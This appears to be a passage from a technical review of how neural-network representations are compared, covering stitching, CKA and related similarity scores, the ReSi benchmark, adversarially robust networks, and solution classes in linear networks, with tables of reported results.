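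How convincing this is depends partly on the artificial images. Athanasiadis and colleagues concede that there is no objective standard for a meaningful similarity score, and they judge their method by whether it agrees with intuition in clear cases. Images optimized from noise can also look very unlike photographs. Two CIFAR-10 networks might respond the same way as each other to every real picture but differently to these images, and the method would count a difference that never appears on the dataset. Counting it is reasonable for studying how the networks would behave on unfamiliar inputs, but less so for studying how they arrange the CIFAR-10 classes.

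### What the methods would report for reordered classes

None of these experiments compared networks that differ only in the order of their classes, but one can calculate the results for two idealized pairs. The first is the earlier pair with four labels in a plane, where B and C trade places. The second is a pair of full-width networks whose ten classes have collapsed completely onto the corners of a regular simplex. All values below are calculated for the embedding layer, not measured.

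| Method | Four labels in a plane, two swapped | Ten collapsed classes, any order |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing single units | Correlation of 0.5 at best | Depends on how one simplex is rotated relative to the other |
| Maximum match | 0 for any ε below 0.71 | 1 |
| Stitching | At most 75% accuracy | No penalty |
| m_CCA | 0.5 | 1 (on the nine directions that vary) |

In the plane, the maximum match is empty even though the networks have one direction in common, because each unit mixes that direction with one that the other network lacks. Stitching also fails. In the sender, A and C have the same midpoint as B and D, and the stitching layer has to preserve that shared midpoint. If all four classes landed in the receiver's correct wedges, the two midpoints would lie on opposite sides of a line through the origin, so at least one class ends up in the wrong wedge.

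The same limit applies to the ten-class rings of Nielsen and colleagues. If two rings order the classes differently and have tight clusters, stitching at the embedding must misplace at least one class, which lowers accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Stitching one layer earlier could give a very different result, because the ResNet-18 still has hundreds of channels there. If a linear map can separate the classes at that layer, the stitching layer can send each class to the position the receiving network uses for it. If accuracy fell sharply at the embedding but only slightly one layer earlier, that would suggest that the networks differ mainly in how they compress the classes into two dimensions.

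For full-width networks, an experiment by Smith and colleagues comes close to a direct test. They stitched a digit classifier to itself but trained the stitching layer on labels shifted by one, so that the combined network had to label a 7 as an 8. When they stitched at later layers, the combined network was about as accurate as the original. A stitching layer in a wide network can thus reassign all ten classes at once, so a low penalty between two full-width CIFAR-10 networks doesn't show whether their classes have the same neighbors. The invariance-aware version probably wouldn't help, because two networks can ignore the same differences between images and still arrange their classes differently.

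## Whether similarity scores follow agreement in predictions

Stitching shows what one network can do with another's features. A more direct approach is to run many networks separately and check whether pairs with more similar representations also agree more in their predictions. Several studies have done this, but they don't all define agreement the same way.

The loosest form of agreement between two networks is equal accuracy. If each network is right on exactly 500 test images that the other gets wrong, their accuracies are equal, but they disagree on at least 1,000 images. In general, two networks with accuracies a and a′ give the same top label on a share of images between a + a′ − 1 and 1 − |a − a′|. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (Sarwate, 2023) uses the established term "churn" for such disagreements between trained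 models. Causes of churn include the random starting weights, the order of the training images and even parallel computation on graphics processors.

Equal top labels are a stricter condition, and equal probabilities are stricter still. Sarwate also proposes comparing how confidence is distributed over the test set, but two networks can have the same distribution while being confident about different images. In the earlier example, where the embeddings of each class's near and far images were swapped, the distributions match exactly but m_CCA is only 0.20.

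### Pairs that differ only in seed

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that covers 24 similarity scores, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests use predictions. For these, the researchers trained ten networks for each combination of architecture and dataset, varying only the seed, which gives 45 pairs per combination. They correlated the similarity of each pair's last hidden layers with the difference between the two networks' accuracies (the accuracy test) or between their individual outputs (the output test).

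One measure for the output test is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence from each network's probabilities to the mean of both networks' probabilities. It can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The tests assume that networks with different predictions should have different representations. The theorem about swapped classes shows that networks with nearly the same predictions can also have different representations. Networks C and D in the cat example, for instance, have a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only 0.00003 nats on their one image. If such a pair arranges the classes differently, a score that correctly detects the difference does worse on the output test as a result. The benchmark therefore measures how well a score tracks predictions, and a low result doesn't mean the score measures representations poorly. Klabunde and colleagues also caution that a difference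 in predictions may come from the output layer rather than the representations.

One of the other four tests checks whether the layers of a single network are less similar the further apart they are. The remaining three compare groups of networks that should differ because of how they were set up. For example, one group learns true labels and another learns random ones, and a score passes if it rates networks as more alike within groups than between them. This assumption is debatable because Morcos and colleagues found that two memorizing networks were no closer to each other than to a network trained on true labels. A score that reproduced their finding would partly fail the test.

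### Vision results, including scores from 2026

Khandait and Gerken ran the accuracy test on four vision architectures trained on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They compared the 24 older scores with their own, which include the random-walk version of CKA described earlier. Two of the new scores combine several layers. To compute them, Khandait and Gerken build a table of transition probabilities between images for each layer and multiply the tables. In the product, a step from one image to another is likely only if images in between link the two from layer to layer. This combined table describes the whole network, and one can compare it with another network's using CKA or distance correlation, a related score.

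The values below are rank correlations. A positive value means that pairs with more similar representations tend to have more similar accuracies.

| Score | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | VGG11 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.20 |
| SVCCA | 0.29 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.30 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.18 | 0.11 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.21 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
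| Neighbor overlap (Jaccard) | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.22 | 0.07 |
| Random-walk CKA (2026) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.01 | −0.21 |
| Several layers, CKA (2026) | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Several layers, distance correlation (2026) | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

These correlations are weak. The best older score reaches 0.36, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.11 on the four architectures, and a different score is best on each of the last two. If 24 unrelated scores had nothing to do with accuracy, their highest correlation over 45 independent pairs would still be about 0.3 by chance. This comparison is rough because the scores are partly related and the pairs share ten networks, but it leaves little clear signal outside ResNet-18. The 2026 scores have the highest value in every column, though they improve on ordinary CKA by only 0.02 on the two ResNets.

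The accuracy test does not establish that representations have little to do with predictions. Networks that differ only in seed usually have similar accuracies, so much of the difference in accuracy may be due to chance, which no similarity score can predict. The test also does not account for which images each network gets wrong.

The language results suggest that the correlation depends a good deal on whether similarity scores are compared with accuracy or with outputs. For the same ten BERT models, which classify movie reviews as positive or negative, the same CKA values have a correlation of −0.06 in the accuracy test and 0.48 in the output test, which uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For SmolLM2, a larger language model, CKA reaches 0.52 in the output test and the multi-layer distance correlation reaches 0.74, compared with 0.57 for the best older score.

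Those correlations may not carry over to CIFAR-10. With two labels, there is only one log-odds and no third label that a network could place nearer to one class than to the other, so the kind of difference that separates networks C and D can't arise. With ten labels, two networks can have nearly equal probabilities but very different log-odds among the unlikely labels, so the output test can miss more differences.

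The multi-layer scores also require choosing which layers to use, and the best choice depends on the test. For the language models, layers from all depths worked best on the accuracy test, and the deepest layers worked best on the output test. Khandait and Gerken note that no score did well in every setting of the original benchmark, and they say the same is true of their own scores.

### High similarity and matching accuracy

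Comparisons between seeds cover a narrow range because all ten networks are about equally good. Almudévar and Ortega covered a much wider range, comparing 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 networks across six datasets, including CIFAR-10.

Their measure of representational similarity is the share of variance in one layer that a map from the other layer can explain:

1 − (mean squared error of the best map) / (variance of the target layer)

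The representational similarity score measures how well a map can turn one network's representations into the other's. It is computed in both directions, and the lower value is kept. The map can be a rotation or reflection, the same with uniform scaling, or any affine map (multiplication by a matrix plus a constant shift). Allowing more maps can only raise the score. Functional similarity is measured by stitching, which feeds one network's representations into the later layers of another, the receiver. The score is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's, again taking the lower of the two directions.

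A perfect representational match guarantees a perfect functional match, because the receiver's later layers then get their usual input. The reverse doesn't hold, as noted earlier, and a nearly perfect match doesn't give the same guarantee. Suppose that 95% of a layer's variance comes from the picture's background and 5% from the object. A sender that reproduces only the background would score 0.95, but the stitched network would receive no information about the object. In the experiment, however, the share of pairs with an accuracy ratio above 0.95 approached 100% as representational similarity approached 1, for all three kinds of map. High accuracy ratios were also frequent at low similarity.

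The paper's layer-pair totals match a design with one network for each architecture and dataset, where every network is compared with itself and with every other network of the same general type. On CIFAR-10, this design gives 2,122 layer pairs, of which 458 (22%) would compare two layers of the same network. Almudévar and Ortega suggest that neighboring layers are often nearly identical, so the most similar pairs may largely come from within the same network. No pair would compare layers from two networks that differ only in seed.

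An accuracy ratio near 1 also doesn't mean the two original networks agree on labels. The stitched network could make different mistakes from the receiver, and a flexible stitching layer can succeed with features the receiver never learned to use. Conversely, networks that agree on every label can have a low ratio. The pair with four labels in a plane and two swapped classes has identical top labels, and at ρ = 12 its probabilities are almost equal too. But stitching the two at the embedding gives at most 75% accuracy, so their functional similarity, which measures whether one network can use the other's features, is at most 0.75.

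CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 broader ones. Almudévar and Ortega kept the networks fixed, trained new output layers for the broad classes, and found that functional similarity was almost always at least as high as for the fine classes. Networks can therefore differ in details that only a finer task would use. Similarly, agreement between two networks on CIFAR-10's ten labels is weak evidence that they would agree on a task such as telling apart breeds of dog.

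### Similar representations and different labels

Two networks can also disagree about labels despite having similar representations. The evidence comes from adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data to make a network robust against them. In 2022, Jones and colleagues proposed that robust networks learn similar representations whatever their architecture or starting weights. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested whether the predictions of such networks also become more similar.

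One study compared networks of up to seven architectures on ImageNet, ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10. The networks in each pair had the same dataset and the same level of robustness. The study measured prediction agreement and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and applied four similarity scores to the last hidden layer: linear CKA, Procrustes, overlap among the ten nearest neighbors, and a score that compares the topology of the two sets of points.

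On ImageNet, all four similarity scores rose with robustness, but prediction agreement fell. The Jensen–Shannon divergence varied more between pairs of networks at high robustness. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100, only neighbor overlap rose significantly with robustness, and the similarity of the CIFAR-10 networks was not high in absolute terms. ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, therefore provides the clearest case of networks that have similar representations but predict different labels.

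Lower accuracy could explain part of the fall in agreement. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 falls from 93.2% for the ordinary network to 86.1% for the most robust one, and that of a ResNeXt-50 falls from 81.5% to 57.5%. Given these accuracies, the two architectures could agree on at most 88% of the images without adversarial training and 71% with it. Klabunde and colleagues checked this explanation and found that agreement was well below the maximum that the accuracies allow. They also found that agreement rises with robustness when measured relative to the range between its lowest and highest possible values, but they give this little weight because the lowest value would require an unlikely pattern of errors. Robust networks clearly disagree about many labels, but it is less certain that they disagree more than their accuracy would suggest.

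If differences in representation caused the disagreements, the images with different labels should have less similar representations. Klabunde and colleagues split the ImageNet images by whether the most robust networks agreed on the label, and on three of the four scores the representations were more similar for the images with different labels. Neighbor overlap was lower for those images, but by less than one neighbor in ten. This is plausible because an image close to the boundary between two classes can change its label after a very small shift in its representation, which would hardly affect a score computed over thousands of images.

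Klabunde and colleagues then replaced the output layer of each of the most robust ImageNet networks and trained only the new layer, for 30 passes through the data. The new classifiers were less accurate than the originals, which would normally lower agreement, but they agreed with each other more. They also agreed more than ordinary networks do, except in pairs that included the weak ResNet-18 classifier. The researchers suggest this may be because layers near the input settle first during normal training, so the output layer gets stable inputs only late and has little time to reach a common solution.

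The experiment shows that the representations can support more consistent labels, but not why the original output layers differed. The researchers describe the new training as a simple setup on the standard training set, and the new classifiers lost some robustness, so the training objective may have changed as well as the time available for training. They also retrained classifiers only on robust networks, and retraining might make ordinary networks agree more too.

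Averages over a whole dataset can hide much variation between images. In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) compared large pretrained vision models such as CLIP and DINOv2 by measuring how many of an image's 50 nearest neighbors they share. A small network given only one model's embedding of an image could predict this overlap, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.77. The overlap is therefore systematically lower for some images than for others. These models differ in training data and objective, so the result may not apply to CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in seed.

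### Which solutions fix the representation

The benchmark results don't show how free the representations were to differ. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out exactly for a linear network with one hidden layer. The network multiplies an input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden representation, then multiplies that by W₂ to get the output W₂W₁x. Training minimizes the squared error. The function depends only on the product W₂W₁, so W₂ can undo any invertible matrix applied to the hidden layer, just as unembeddings can for embeddings.

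The hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that don't matter for the task, as long as W₂ cancels or ignores them. This is the linear counterpart of the spare dimensions in a full-width classifier. Braun and colleagues distinguish four kinds of solution, all with the lowest possible training error:

| Solution | What else it minimizes | Similarity table of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
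| Least squares | Size of W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden activations and W₂ | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | Size of W₁ and W₂ | Fixed by the training data |

"Size" means the sum of squared entries, and the similarity table holds the inner products between all pairs of inputs, as in linear CKA. In the last two rows, the hidden representation is fixed up to a rotation or reflection, so two solutions of the same kind have a linear CKA of 1. In the first two rows, the representation is so loosely constrained that the researchers could arrange the hidden points in the shape of an elephant without changing any output on the training data.

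The four-point example shows how keeping weights small removes the freedom to stretch hidden coordinates. Suppose the task is to reproduce two input coordinates. One network uses the identity matrix for both W₁ and W₂, so its squared weights sum to 4. A second network stretches the second hidden coordinate tenfold in W₁ and shrinks it back in W₂. Its outputs are the same, but its squared weights sum to 102.01. A penalty on squared weights therefore rules out the stretch but allows a rotation, which leaves the sum at 4. This supports Kornblith and colleagues' argument that stretches should count as differences when studying what training produces.

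Braun and colleagues also asked which practical demands would favor the fixed representations. Robustness to noise in the weights does, because errors in W₂ have a larger effect when the hidden activations are large. The expected loss under such noise grows with the squared size of W₂ and of the hidden activations, which is what the third kind of solution minimizes. Low error on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs don't favor the fixed representations, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁.

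In simulations, the researchers moved networks at random among the solutions of one kind and predicted one network's hidden layer from another's by linear regression. Pairs with the same function had slightly higher scores on average than pairs with different functions, but the kind of solution affected the scores more. Correlations between similarity tables were stable only when both networks had fixed representations. Even then, two networks with the same function didn't match perfectly if one was of the third kind and the other of the fourth, because those kinds have different tables.

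CIFAR-10 classifiers are nonlinear and minimize cross-entropy, so none of these theorems applies to them directly. However, Braun and colleagues tested a small nonlinear network on handwritten digits. They reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants while keeping every predicted label on the training set the same, although the outputs behind those labels could change. In a separate test, they made changes that left the outputs exactly the same, such as adding hidden units that the output layer ignores. These changes could also remove the visible class structure from the similarity table. Most of the altered networks were more sensitive to noise in the weights than the original.

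All the altered networks were made deliberately, and the analysis doesn't assume any training method. It does suggest why independently trained networks might have similar representations even though matching outputs don't require it. Weight decay, or a tendency of gradient descent toward small weights, would favor the same representation each time. If so, a high similarity score reflects a shared bias in training as much as a shared function.

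### Agreement away from the test images

Prediction agreement on CIFAR-10 usually means agreement on the 10,000 test photographs, a tiny part of all possible inputs. A decision region is the set of inputs to which a network gives the same label, including inputs that don't look like photographs. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues visualized these regions and compared them between training runs in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022). Runs with the same architecture gave strongly similar regions, especially in wide networks, while different architectures gave visibly different regions. Wide networks that differ only in seed therefore seem to agree well beyond the test images.

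Somepalli and colleagues found highly reproducible decision boundaries in very narrow and very wide networks, and less reproducible ones in between. They connect this pattern to double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as networks get larger. Morcos and colleagues, by contrast, found that representations became steadily more alike as networks got wider. If the two ranges of width overlap, some narrow networks reproduce their decision regions without reproducing their representations. The two teams used different architectures, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

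Decision regions record only top labels, but they can still show something about how the classes are arranged. In a network with two-dimensional embeddings, gradually changing a photograph of a truck into one of a horse moves the embedding continuously through the plane. If the two classes are neighbors on the ring, the label can switch directly from "truck" to "horse". Otherwise, the path must cross the wedge of at least one other class, unless it passes exactly through the origin. Two networks that agree on every test photograph but order the ring differently could therefore label the images in between differently. In a full-width network, all ten classes can border one another, so the intermediate labels would be much weaker evidence about the arrangement.
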